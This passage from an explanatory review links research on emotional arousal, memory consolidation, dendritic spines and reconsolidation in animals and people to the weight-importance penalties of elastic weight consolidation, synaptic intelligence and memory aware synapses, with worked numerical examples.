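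The benefit may also depend on what the person is looking at. Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, showed objects and outdoor scenes to eight patients over 14 sessions. A day later, stimulation had raised the average score for objects by 0.23 but barely changed the score for scenes (−0.04). In five of the patients, electrical pulses in the amygdala produced larger responses in the front of the hippocampus, which is more involved in memory for objects, than in the back, which is more involved in memory for scenes. This suggests that the amygdala influences memory most where its connections are strongest.

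The contrast between objects and scenes needs confirmation. A standard test of whether the effect of stimulation differed between them gave p = 0.21, while a direct comparison of the gains in each session gave p = 0.002. The direct comparison removes differences in how well a patient remembered objects and scenes without stimulation, which may be why its result was clearer. The sample was small, though, with only eight patients. Without stimulation, they also remembered scenes less well than objects, so those memories may have been too weak for stimulation to improve.

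### Routes that bypass the amygdala

These experiments suggest that activating the amygdala is enough to improve some memories, but arousal might also improve memory without it. People with damage to both amygdalae generally have good memory, but they typically don't remember emotional words, pictures or stories better than neutral ones. This suggests that the amygdala is necessary for at least some effects of emotion on memory.

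*Peripherally-administered amphetamine induces plasticity in medial prefrontal cortex and nucleus accumbens* (McDonald, Hong and colleagues, 2023) argues that amphetamine can affect plasticity through routes that bypass the amygdala. Once a day for ten days, the researchers gave rats either amphetamine, which can improve memory when given after training, or salt water. Half of the rats had extensive amygdala damage. A month later, neurons in two other brain regions had more dendritic branches in the rats that had received amphetamine, whether or not they had the damage. If amphetamine affected plasticity only through the amygdala, the damage should have prevented this.

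The experiment began with only three rats in each of four groups, and one died before the end. The analysis also counted each half of a brain as a separate subject, which makes the results look more certain than 11 animals can justify. More branches also do not necessarily mean better memory. An earlier study by McDonald and colleagues is more directly relevant. It found that rats with large amygdala lesions still showed the normal improvement from a treatment given after training on a navigation task that depends on the hippocampus.

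The disagreement is partly about which task and drug to consider. The amygdala can strengthen consolidation in the hippocampus, but a drug could produce a similar effect by acting on the hippocampus directly. The locus coeruleus also connects directly to the hippocampus, so noradrenaline could act there as well as through the amygdala.

### When a later event preserves a weak memory

Ordinary events can also affect the consolidation of other memories, without drugs or electrodes. In behavioural tagging, training that would normally leave only a brief memory produces a lasting one if a novel or stressful event happens shortly before or after it. The proposed explanation extends synaptic tagging and capture from brain slices to live animals, suggesting that the weak training sets the tags and the other event supplies the plasticity-related proteins (PRPs).

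Peshev and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by da Cunha and colleagues that fits this account. Animals explored some objects for four minutes, too briefly to form a lasting memory of their locations. An hour later, the experimenters stressed some of the animals by placing them on a raised platform, and these animals kept the memory. Drugs that blocked corticosterone receptors in the CA1 region of the hippocampus prevented the effect, so the hormone seems to have acted there, whether or not it also acted through the amygdala. In experiments by Ballarini and colleagues (2009), exploring an open area similarly helped preserve weak memories, though novelty may work through different circuits from fear.

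Peshev and colleagues tried to produce behavioural tagging with coyote urine, which rats innately find aversive. They exposed rats to it for four minutes soon after weak training on the locations of objects. Ninety minutes later, the hippocampus contained more of the active form of CREB, a protein that helps switch on genes for PRPs. Infusing propranolol into the amygdala after the exposure prevented the increase. But rats that smelled the urine remembered the locations no better a day later than rats that did not. The researchers had let all the rats get used to the setting the day before, which may have reduced the effect, as it did in the clenbuterol experiment. The result suggests that signs of increased PRP production in the hippocampus do not, on their own, show that memory has improved.

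Behavioural tagging is harder to trace to particular synapses than the effect in slices. Frey and Morris knew that their two pathways reached the same cells. But when a rat explores objects and then stands on a platform, nobody knows whether the two experiences activate the same neurons, let alone which synapses acquire tags. The stress of the platform might instead lead the brain to replay recent experiences, or change the hippocampus in some other way that helps recent memories in general. Blocking protein synthesis could show that the effect requires new proteins, but not which synapses captured them. A limited time window is consistent with tagging, but also with replay, which might favour recent events.

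### Can a shock strengthen memories from before it?

Dunsmoor and colleagues (2015) reported a more selective effect in people. *Individual differences in emotional learning–driven prioritization of neutral episodic memories*, by Baczkowski, Sakaki and colleagues, describes their experiment. Participants first looked at pictures of animals and tools. They then saw new pictures of both, and received mild electric shocks with some of the pictures from one category. If that category was animals, for example, then on a surprise test a day later they were better at recognising the animals they had seen before any shock than the tools from the same phase.

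The review *Behavioral Tagging* reports that the benefit did not appear on an immediate test or for pictures that participants had already encoded strongly. Both findings are compatible with tagging, since consolidation takes time and a strong memory might not need PRPs from another event. But tagging doesn't obviously explain why the shocks would help only one category. The participants saw the animals and tools mixed together, so both should have left recent tags. For tagging to explain this, the animal pictures would have to share more neurons with one another than with the tools, so that shocks paired with animals mainly supplied PRPs to neurons involved in remembering animals. This is possible, but the experiment didn't measure neurons.

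Kalbe and Schwabe (2021) closely repeated the procedure in four studies with 285 participants in total. Participants remembered pictures from the shock category better if they had seen them during the shock phase, so the shocks did affect memory. But Kalbe and Schwabe found no consistent benefit for related pictures from before or after that phase.

*Is there selective retroactive memory enhancement in humans?* (Koevoet and Postma, 2023) combined 14 experiments with 637 participants. It measured the effect as the average difference in memory between the two categories, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. The table compares its simple average with estimates that correct for the tendency of small experiments to report larger effects.

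| Analysis | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments, uncorrected | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| All experiments, corrected | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Test at least an hour later, corrected | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.22 |
| Test at least an hour later and electric shocks, corrected | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.21 |

The last two rows address the objection that some experiments left too little time for consolidation or used events that were not arousing enough. Limiting the analysis to experiments with a delay and shocks did not reveal the effect.

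The correction makes such a difference because the experiments with significant effects were small, averaging about 29 participants. Koevoet and Postma calculate that an experiment needs 243 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.16. By the same method, an experiment with 29 participants has that chance only if the true effect is nearly 0.5. A small experiment that finds a significant effect is therefore likely to overestimate it, and experiments that find none are less likely to be published.

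The selective effect is therefore doubtful, though a small one remains possible. In the corrected analysis of all 14 experiments, the data were only about three times as probable without an effect as with one, and the interval included 0.16. Kalbe and Schwabe supplied nearly half of the participants, so the meta-analysis is not independent of their replications.

Baczkowski and colleagues reanalysed the data from those 285 people to see whether averages had hidden an effect in some of them. They found two patterns. In one, the benefit for the shock category was modest and limited to pictures from the shock phase. In the other, it was larger and extended to later pictures. Neither pattern included a clear benefit for earlier pictures. A later version of the analysis, *Divergent modes of episodic organization underlie whether emotional learning enhances memory*, proposes that some people organise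 memories more by time and others more by emotional relevance. The researchers found these groups by searching existing data, so the division needs testing in new participants. Rewards may not produce the selective effect either. Patil and colleagues had reported that pairing one category with money improved memory for earlier pictures from that category, but *Reward conditioning may not have an effect on category-specific memory* disputes this.

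Other designs have produced more encouraging results. In *Emotional learning retroactively promotes memory integration through rapid neural reactivation and reorganization*, participants learned pairs of faces and objects, and then one member of some pairs became associated with something unpleasant. This improved memory for the earlier pairings in two studies. But the improvement was rapid and seemed limited to pairs that participants had encoded vividly, whereas behavioural tagging should mainly help weak memories after a delay. The improvement may instead have come from reactivating the earlier pair when one member became important.

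The role of time was clearer in *Prioritizing Detailed Item Memories Through Post-Encoding Motivation Requires Consolidation*, where Chamberlain, Shohamy and Baldassano (2026) told participants which items were worth remembering. Participants who learned this before seeing an item remembered it better on both immediate and delayed tests. Learning it afterward helped only on a test 24 hours later. The result appeared in two samples. It supports the idea that later events can influence consolidation, but because the study tested motivation, it doesn't show that a shock strengthens memory for everything related to it.

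### What salience tracks

Salience, the degree to which something stands out as significant, depends partly on intensity and partly on what a person is trying to do. The review *Dissociating and linking divergent effects of emotion on cognition* describes experiments in which participants saw a neutral object shortly before an emotional stimulus. The stimulus improved their memory of the object if the object had priority for them, and impaired that memory if it didn't.

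This is often useful, because a frightening event may happen again, and the signs that came before it could warn of it. But intensity and immediate relevance are only rough guides to what will be worth keeping. The abstract of *Memory Boost for Recurring Emotional Events Is Driven by Initial Amygdala Response* (2025) notes that vivid memory for emotional events is generally adaptive but may contribute to disorders such as post-traumatic stress disorder. Inman and colleagues improved memory for randomly chosen pictures, so activity in the amygdala can strengthen a memory that has no special value to the person.

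Arousal may also help an animal learn a response, then largely fade as the response becomes more useful. In eyeblink conditioning, an animal hears a tone before a stimulus that makes it blink, such as a mild shock near the eye, and learns to blink in advance. Its heart rate and blood pressure rise during the first few trials, then fall as the learned blink becomes more reliable. Chau and Galvez review evidence that amygdala lesions slow this learning if made before training but do not affect performance if made afterwards.

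## Do consolidated memories survive later learning?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues based EWC on the claim that consolidated synapses become less plastic, so later learning does not change them. The claim is right only if a skill depends on particular synapses, those synapses last, and they last because they have become harder to change. Three of the mouse experiments that Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite provide evidence on different parts of the claim.

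### Spines that outlast training

In *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, Yang, Pan and Gan (2009) trained mice on a rotarod, a rod that spins faster and faster until the mouse falls off. Each mouse's daily score was the average speed it reached over 20 trials. The researchers thinned a small patch of skull, repeatedly photographed the same dendrites in the motor cortex, and counted the spines that had appeared or disappeared.

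Within two days, training produced new spines amounting to about 5% of the total. Running a similar distance on a slow, steady rod did not have this effect, so exercise alone can't explain it. More than three-quarters of the new spines disappeared over the following two weeks, though more survived if training continued. A mouse's score on day 7 correlated very closely with the number of spines that had formed in the first two days and were still present (r = 0.93), but not with the total number of new spines (r = −0.13).

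This evidence is correlational. The surviving spines may have carried the skill, or mice that practised more effectively may have both run better and kept more spines. The score also correlated with the loss of older spines (r = 0.94), so learning the skill seems to have removed connections as well as added them. The review *Dendritic Spine Plasticity* describes similar results in mice that learned to reach for food through a narrow gap. About half of the new spines lasted eight days, and prolonged training removed so many older ones that spine density returned to normal.

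The word "lifelong" in the title depends on extrapolation. Of 42 spines that formed in the motor cortex during two days of training, two were still there three months later. That is about 5%, but with so few spines a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 16%. For longer periods, Yang and colleagues fitted curves to counts from the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that about 0.8% of the spines formed each day belong to a very stable group with an average lifetime, τ, of 73 to 80 months. If spines in this group disappear at a constant rate, the share remaining after t months is

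e^(−t/τ).

If τ is 80 months and a mouse lives 36 months, about 64% would last for the rest of its life. The spines that form during two days of learning and survive to the end would then be only about 0.04% of all spines, but Yang and colleagues calculate that this could still be about two million spines in the mouse cortex. These figures depend on the fitted curve continuing to hold, because nobody can observe an average lifetime twice as long as the animal's.

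The same paper contains a more direct test of whether old connections survive new experience. Some mice lived in cages hung with strings of beads, which the researchers rearranged every day. Over five months, adult mice in these cages kept about 83% of their existing spines, compared with 86% in standard cages. In younger mice, the figures over one month were 73% and 78%. Most old spines survived, but mice with richer experience lost slightly more of them.

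Mice that had trained for a week at one month old still ran better at four months than untrained mice, although they had lost about 30% of the spines they had at one month. This suggests that the skill did not require every old connection. However, the test measured how well the skill lasted, not how well it withstood a competing task.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the result as an increase in the volume of individual spines, but Yang and colleagues counted spines and did not report their size. The difference matters because spines with larger heads generally have stronger synapses, as *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* explains. According to *Actin Cytoskeleton Role in the Maintenance of Neuronal Morphology and Long-Term Memory*, spines in the adult mouse cortex can last for months while changing considerably in size,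 with larger spines changing by larger amounts, so a spine can survive without keeping its strength. In EWC, the penalty pulls a weight back towards a particular value, the anchor, and a spine's survival does not show that anything in the brain does the same for its strength.

### Erasing a new skill with light

Hayashi-Takagi, Yagishita and colleagues (2015), in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex*, tested whether a skill depends on particular spines by shrinking those spines after learning. They used an engineered protein that collects in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. When they shone the light on the motor cortex of mice that had learned a motor task, the mice lost the improvement they had gained from training.

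In the same region, shrinking the spines that a different motor task had strengthened had no such effect, so the loss was probably not due to the light itself or to general damage. According to the summary in UNC School of Medicine's *Erasing memories of mice with a beam of light*, only 10–20% of neurons had labelled spines, with about 100 on each. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, a review of such methods, adds that erasing the spines from rotarod training did not affect a previously learned task. It also notes that the procedure cannot restore the spines, so researchers could not test whether the skill would come back.

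This is causal evidence that a new skill depends on a particular set of spines, but it is less informative about old skills. *The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that the light disrupted performance when applied immediately or one day after training, but not two days after. By then the skill may no longer have depended on those spines, or too little of the protein may have remained in them for the light to work. The experiment also did not test whether the spines would resist later learning.

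### Learning on separate branches

The third experiment did test one task against another. Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca2+ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, recorded calcium spikes (brief surges of calcium in a dendrite) while mice learned different motor tasks. The tasks included running forward and backward on a small treadmill, according to Neuroscience News' *Tracking Dendritic Activity During Learning Reveals How the Brain Encodes and Stores*. Different tasks set off calcium spikes on different branches of the same neuron, and the spikes strengthened spines active on those branches at the time.

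Cichon and Gan then switched off inhibitory neurons that contain somatostatin. With these neurons off, different tasks often set off calcium spikes on the same branches. Spines that one task had strengthened became weaker if they were active just before calcium spikes from another task. Learning the second task also disrupted the mice's improvement on the first.

Switching off the inhibitory neurons shows that they help to prevent interference, which the recordings of normal learning can't show because they are correlational. The experiment is weaker evidence that the neurons do this by keeping tasks on separate branches, because silencing a whole class of inhibitory neurons has many other effects in the cortex.

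If Cichon and Gan are right about the branches, their experiment supports a different kind of protection from EWC's. The strengthened spines stayed strong when the later task used other branches and weakened when it used the same ones, so they had not become rigid, at least under these artificial conditions. In the two-weight example, this would be like sending the changes for task B to w₂ from the start, without making w₁ harder to change.

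Researchers disagree about how often branches act separately. For *Functional clustering of dendritic activity during decision-making*, Kerlin, Mohar and colleagues (2019) built a microscope that could record from up to 300 micrometres of connected dendrite at once, along with the cell body or the main dendritic trunk. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited two seconds and then licked left or right. Most calcium signals occurred throughout the cell at once. In the outer branches of the type of neuron that Cichon and Gan had studied, about 15% of the activity above a chosen threshold was independent of the rest of the cell, after correction for false positives.

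Kerlin and colleagues also found some separation once they had removed the estimated cell-wide component. Signals related to different parts of the task differed between branches, and nearby spines tended to have similar signals. They recorded only five neurons of this type, and the mice performed one task rather than learning two in succession, so this was not a replication. The results make it seem less typical for each task to have entirely separate branches, but they are compatible with tasks affecting some branches more than others.

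### Extinction and the return of fear

Fear conditioning provides another way to test whether old learning survives. An animal hears a tone before each foot shock until the tone makes it freeze. In extinction, the experimenter plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the freezing declines. If extinction erased the earlier learning, the fear should not return without further pairings of tone and shock.

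Extinguished fear often returns. Ploski and McIntyre (2015), in *Emotional modulation of synapses, circuits and memory*, note that this is a limitation of exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face something they fear. The fear can come back over time, after another unpleasant event, or outside the place where it was extinguished. The usual explanation is that the animal learns something new (that the tone is now safe), which competes with the old memory without replacing it. A consolidated memory can therefore survive later learning even when the animal's behaviour suggests it is gone.

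Extinction can partly reverse the effects of conditioning on spines. Xu, Geron and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized extinction of fear memory depends on co-allocation of synaptic plasticity*, found that fear conditioning removed about 10% of the spines on neurons in the mouse motor cortex, while untrained mice lost about 5%. Spines that had become more active during the tone were more likely to disappear than those that had become less active (14% against 1.5%). Extinction then produced new spines, 92% of which responded to the tone with increased activity, compared with 51% of existing spines.

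The number of spines lost or gained correlated with how much the mice froze, but this does not prove that the spines controlled the fear. If the changes in spines did contribute, part of this memory consisted of missing connections. A mark on strengthened synapses could not protect that part, because the lost synapses were no longer there to be marked.

Xu and colleagues also found that extinguishing one learned fear can weaken others. This happened in mice that had learned to fear three or four tones, but hardly at all in mice that had learned to fear two. Temporarily inactivating the motor cortex during extinction prevented the other fears from weakening.

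The difference seems to depend on where the earlier spine losses occurred. In one comparison, 71% of the neurons that lost spines after the first tone also lost spines after the second, so separate neurons could not explain why the memories stayed independent. The losses were mainly on different branches with two tones but often on the same branches with three or more, and extinction then formed new spines that were not specific to one tone.

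This agrees with Cichon and Gan's view that memories interfere more when they share branches. But Xu and colleagues increased the sharing by activating somatostatin neurons, whereas Cichon and Gan had increased it by switching them off. The effect of these neurons may depend on the kind of learning, or on whether the learning adds or removes spines. Gan led both studies, so evidence from other laboratories would be especially useful.

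### Can recalling a memory make it changeable again?

Extinction usually leaves the old memory available, but some experiments suggest that a reminder can make the memory itself vulnerable. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone, then played it again a day or more later. Immediately afterwards, they infused the amygdala with anisomycin, the protein synthesis blocker that Frey and Morris had used in slices. When the rats next heard the tone, they froze much less than untreated rats. Without the reminder, the drug had no such effect.

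Nader and colleagues concluded that recall had made the memory unstable again, and that the brain needed new proteins to stabilise it, a process called reconsolidation. If consolidation had made the memory permanently stable, blocking protein production after consolidation should have had no effect. The comparison with rats that received no reminder makes general damage to the amygdala an unlikely explanation. The drug might still have made the memory harder to recall without destroying it, and other researchers have not always reproduced this kind of amnesia.

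A related method uses training instead of a drug. In 2009 Monfils and colleagues gave rats a single brief reminder before extinction, and their fear did not return under the conditions that usually bring it back. They proposed that the reminder had destabilised the memory so that extinction could modify it. Ploski and McIntyre report that some laboratories do not find this lasting reduction in fear.

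Monfils and others investigated whether differences between rats could explain the disagreement. They separated rats that turned towards a signal for food from rats that did not. A reminder followed by extinction prevented the spontaneous recovery of fear in both groups, but the response to the food signal returned only in the rats that did not turn towards it. These differences might therefore explain some failures with rewards, but not the failures with fear.

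Ploski and McIntyre note that not every memory becomes unstable when an animal recalls it, and that destabilising a memory seems to require the cell to break down existing proteins. They also describe an experiment in which researchers tried to improve extinction in rats by infusing the drug rolipram into the hippocampus. The rats became more afraid, perhaps because the drug had strengthened the original memory. An experience that resembles the original event might therefore weaken a memory, strengthen it or create a competing one.

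Mau and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that the brain continually updates memories rather than storing them as fixed records. The disputed replications make it hard to say how often reconsolidation happens. But if it happens at all, consolidation cannot always make the underlying synapses permanently resistant to change.

### Vivid memories of hearing the news

People often have vivid memories of where they were when they heard shocking news. Psychologists call these flashbulb memories, a name that suggests they stay fixed like a photograph. Researchers can test this by questioning people soon after the event and again later, then comparing their answers.

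William Hirst and colleagues asked people in the United States how they had learned of the attacks of September 11, 2001, first within about a week and again after 11, 25 and 119 months. Their ten-year results, published in 2015, showed that consistency with the first answers fell quickly during the first year and then changed little. Confidence remained high throughout. When people's accounts of how they had heard the news changed, they were more likely to repeat the new version in later surveys than to return to the original. People were more likely to correct mistakes about the attacks themselves, perhaps because they kept encountering the facts in the news and in conversation.

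A strong emotional memory can thus become stable after some of its details have changed, and the person may not notice. The surveys cannot show what happened in synapses, because an altered account could come from changes in the stored memory, mistakes in recalling the event, or the many conversations people have about such events. The first answers may also contain errors, since the researchers had no independent record of where each person had been.

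### Keeping stable and changing values in different places

The evidence so far concerns skills and memories. Research on reward comes closer to preferences, because it measures what an animal chooses or looks at. Okihide Hikosaka's group studied how monkeys learn which visual objects lead to a reward. Over many days, some objects always brought a large reward and others always brought a small one. For another set of objects, the researchers repeatedly switched which ones brought the large reward, so the monkeys had to keep relearning their values.

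In 2013 Hyoung Kim and Hikosaka reported that these two kinds of value depend on different parts of the caudate nucleus. The caudate is part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Neurons in its front part, the head, responded to values that had recently changed, while neurons in its tail responded to values that had stayed the same over long training. Inactivating the head made the monkeys worse at distinguishing objects by their changing values, and inactivating the tail made them worse at distinguishing objects by their stable values.

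In earlier work by the group, neurons in a region that receives signals from the caudate still distinguished high-value from low-value objects after more than 100 days without further training. The monkeys also tended to look at the high-value objects even when looking no longer earned them a reward.

This arrangement could protect old values without marking particular synapses as important. If recent changes mainly affect the head of the caudate, a short run of unusual rewards can change the monkey's current behaviour while leaving the long-term value in the tail largely intact. Individual synapses in the tail may also become more stable, but the experiments did not test this. The drawback is that an outdated value may still influence behaviour, as when a monkey keeps looking at an object that no longer brings a reward.

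### From remembered rewards to a person's values

The monkeys' values were expected rewards, not values such as honesty. A person may expect a bribe to be very rewarding and still refuse it. Honesty also applies to situations the person has never encountered, so it can't consist only of a list of objects or actions and their past rewards.

The other experiments are further from values in this sense. They measured how fast mice ran on a rod, how long rodents froze when they heard a tone, and how consistently people described a past event. None tested whether changing a tagged or strengthened synapse would change a person's values.

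A direct test would require researchers to identify the synapses that an experience had strengthened, weaken them, and show that the person then acted less honestly in many unrelated situations. They would also have to show that the person still remembered the relevant events and understood what honesty required, because a loss of memory or understanding could also explain the change. The light experiment in mice used similar logic, but it involved adding a gene to neurons and destroying dendritic spines, which nobody could ethically do to a person for this purpose.

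Even excellent evidence about memories might not apply to values, because the two can change independently. Someone may forget every childhood lesson about honesty and still be honest. Another person may remember for decades how he won an argument by lying, but go from being proud of it to being ashamed.

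## How do elastic weight consolidation and its relatives decide which weights to protect?

To find the spines that a mouse's new skill depended on, Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues needed an engineered protein and blue light. The question is much easier to approach in an artificial network, because a programmer can read every weight, and training already calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), synaptic intelligence (SI) and memory aware synapses (MAS) use this kind of information to give every weight an importance score. All three then train on new data with a loss of the form

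loss on new data + penalty strength × Σ importance score × (weight − anchor)².

The anchor is the weight's value at the end of earlier training, and the added sum is the importance penalty. The three methods differ mainly in how they calculate the scores.

### The old task as a prior

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive EWC by treating training as inference about unknown weights, with the data as evidence. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the data, so lowering it means finding weights that make the data more probable.

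Suppose a network has trained on task A and now faces task B. Write w for the full set of weights. Bayes' rule gives

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant.

The left side measures how plausible each setting of the weights is given both datasets. On the right, the first term is minus the loss on task B. The second is the posterior from task A, which represents what A's data imply about the weights and serves as the prior for task B. A's data appear only in this second term, so anyone who kept the posterior could delete the data and still train as if both tasks were present.

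Nobody can calculate the distribution exactly, because it covers every combination of values for what may be millions of weights. EWC approximates it with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, using a technique called Laplace's method. Training on A has found weights w* where p(w | A) is at a peak, at least locally, and these become the centre of the Gaussian and the anchor of the penalty. At a peak the slope is zero, so close to it the curvature determines how quickly the probability falls:

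−log p(w | A) ≈ ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)(wⱼ − w*ⱼ) + constant.

The numbers Hᵢⱼ are second derivatives, and together they form the precision of the Gaussian. For a single weight, precision is 1 divided by the variance. The higher the precision, the narrower the range of values for that weight that fit the data from A. EWC uses precision as its measure of importance.

H has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, so it ignores cases where two weights could safely change together but neither could safely change alone.

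### Estimating the precision

Second derivatives are expensive to calculate, even on the diagonal, so EWC estimates them from the Fisher information:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, w) / ∂wᵢ)².

Here x is an input from the old data and y is a label drawn at random from the network's own predictions for x. The expression in brackets is the rate at which the log probability of y changes with weight i, measured at the anchor. A weight scores highly if small changes to it strongly affect the predicted probabilities.

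A model with one weight shows what the average does. Let it answer "yes" to an input x with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The slope is (1 − p)x when the label is "yes" and −px when it is "no", and the average square works out as

F = p(1 − p)x².

For a given p, doubling the input quadruples the score, because it doubles the weight's influence on the answer. The score also falls as the model becomes more confident. With x = 1, it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

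Kirkpatrick and colleagues list three reasons for using the Fisher information. Near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of the loss. It requires only first derivatives, which training calculates anyway. It is also never negative, so the penalty never decreases as a weight moves away from its anchor.

A more careful version of this step appears in a short note by Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, then

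H ≈ N × F + curvature of the original prior,

where N is the number of examples in A. The original prior corresponds to weight decay, a common training technique that pulls all weights gently towards zero. EWC ignores that term and replaces N with an adjustable constant, λ. Huszár notes that the substitution has a use, because with limited data Laplace's method tends to make the distribution too narrow, and λ lets the researcher correct for this.

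Researchers calculate the importance scores in different ways. They often use the correct labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions, which gives a quantity called the empirical Fisher. The original paper on elastic weight consolidation (EWC) left room for such choices. According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), it did not describe the implementation well and came with no official code, though a large proportion of studies still use EWC as a baseline. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, objects that examples the network fits well barely affect the scores. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) adds a step to the calculation to try to make the scores more accurate.

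### The loss and the spring

With these approximations, training on task B minimises

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w*ᵢ)².

L_B(w) is the loss on task B alone, and the sum runs over all the weights. For each weight i, wᵢ is the current value, w*ᵢ is the anchor and Fᵢ is the importance score. The penalty strength λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training on B, and as λ grows, every weight with a score above zero stays closer to its anchor.

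The penalty adds λFᵢ(wᵢ − w*ᵢ) to the slope of the loss for weight i. This term acts like a spring with stiffness λFᵢ, pulling the weight back harder the further it moves from its anchor w*ᵢ, hence the name "elastic". At the start of task B every weight is at its anchor, so the term is zero and the first training step is the same as it would be without EWC.

EWC also needs a good solution for task B to exist near the anchor. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that this is likely in a large network, where many settings of the weights perform equally well. In the example from the first section, w₂ had no effect on task A, so its score is zero and EWC does not penalize changes to it. EWC therefore reaches (1, 2), which solves both tasks, for any positive λ.

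### A case where the tasks compete

Usually the tasks disagree to some extent. Take a network with two weights whose anchor is (1, 1) and whose importance scores are 4 and 0.01. The old-task loss is

½ [4(w₁ − 1)² + 0.01(w₂ − 1)²].

The new-task loss is ½ [(w₁ + 1)² + (w₂ + 1)²], which is lowest at (−1, −1), so the new task pulls both weights equally far from the anchor. The old task, however, depends heavily on the first weight and hardly at all on the second.

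With λ = 1, the combined loss is lowest where its slope for each weight is zero:

(wᵢ + 1) + Fᵢ(wᵢ − 1) = 0, so wᵢ = (Fᵢ − 1)/(Fᵢ + 1).

This gives w₁ = 3/5 = 0.6 and w₂ = −0.99/1.01, or about −0.98. The important weight moves a fifth of the way from its anchor to the best value for the new task, and the unimportant one moves almost all the way. The table compares this with other ways of training on the new task.

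| Training on the new task | w₁ | w₂ | Old-task loss | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1.00 | −1.00 | 8.02 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty of the same average strength | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.60 | −0.98 | 0.34 | 1.28 |
| EWC, λ = 0.1 | −0.43 | −1.00 | 4.10 | 0.16 |
| EWC, λ = 10 | 0.95 | −0.82 | 0.02 | 1.92 |

The uniform penalty replaces both scores with their average, 2.005. On both tasks, it does worse than EWC with λ = 1, because it lets the first weight move too far and holds back the second for almost no benefit.

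Raising λ preserves performance on the old task but makes the new one harder to learn. A very high value also holds back weights that hardly matter to the old task. At λ = 100, the second weight stops halfway, at 0, although moving it the rest of the way would barely increase the old task's loss.

The example favors EWC because the old-task loss exactly equals the penalty with λ = 1, so EWC ends where training on both tasks together would have ended. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss, and the approximation usually gets worse as the weights move away from the anchor.

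### Synaptic intelligence: a tally kept during training

EWC calculates its scores after training on a task, from slopes at a single point. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, proposed gathering them along the way. When training moves the weights by a small step, the loss changes by approximately

Σₖ gₖ Δwₖ,

where gₖ is the slope of the loss for weight k and Δwₖ is the change in that weight. Each term is one weight's share of the change, so adding up a weight's terms over the whole of training estimates how much it contributed to the fall in the loss.

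The algorithm has four steps:

1. At the start of a task, record the value of every weight and set a tally ωₖ to zero for each.
2. At every training step, add −gₖΔwₖ to ωₖ. The minus sign makes a contribution positive when it lowers the loss.
3. At the end of the task, find how far each weight has moved in total, Dₖ, and add ωₖ / (Dₖ² + ξ) to its importance score Ωₖ.
4. Make the current weights the new anchor, w*, and train on the next task with the penalty c Σₖ Ωₖ(wₖ − w*ₖ)².

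Here c is the penalty strength. The small constant ξ prevents the score from becoming enormous when a weight has hardly moved.

Dividing by the squared displacement corrects for how far a weight traveled. In the two-weight example, suppose training on the old task took both weights from 0 to 1. The first weight's share of the old-task loss fell from 2 to 0, so its score is 2/1² = 2. If it had started at −9, its share would have fallen by 200 over a distance of 10, and its score would still be 200/10² = 2. The second weight scores 0.005. With c = 1 and ξ = 0, the penalty is 2(w₁ − 1)² + 0.005(w₂ − 1)². This is the same as EWC's penalty with λ = 1, so SI would also end at (0.6, −0.98).

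Zenke and colleagues prove that SI's scores recover the curvature when the loss is quadratic and the weights do not interact, and under a few other simple conditions. For a general loss, the curvature changes during training and no exact relationship holds. In their experiments, the scores still correlated with measures taken at the end of training, which may explain why the two methods performed similarly.

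The tally also tends to be too high. Networks usually estimate slopes from small batches of examples, which adds noise. In plain gradient descent, the change in a weight is proportional to minus the estimated slope, so the product in step 2 contains the square of the noise, which is always positive and doesn't cancel out. Finite step sizes also raise the tally, even without noise. If the first weight in the example moves from 0 to 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, its tally reaches 2.5, although the loss falls by only 2. If the tally were exact, setting c to 1 would weight old and new tasks equally. Because the tally tends to be too high, Zenke and colleagues usually set c below 1.

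SI has to calculate importance during training, so it suits networks trained from scratch. A network already trained on other data may depend heavily on some weights that change little in later training, and SI will then score them too low. This is one of the objections to SI in the paper that introduced MAS.

### Memory aware synapses: sensitivity of the output

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measured how much the network's output depends on each weight, without asking whether the output is correct. If F(x; w) is the output for input x, and the network processes N inputs, the score of weight i is

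Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ ‖∂F(xₖ; w)/∂wᵢ‖.

The double bars denote the length of a vector, since most networks have several outputs. The score is the average amount the output would change per unit change in the weight. The penalty has the same form as SI's.

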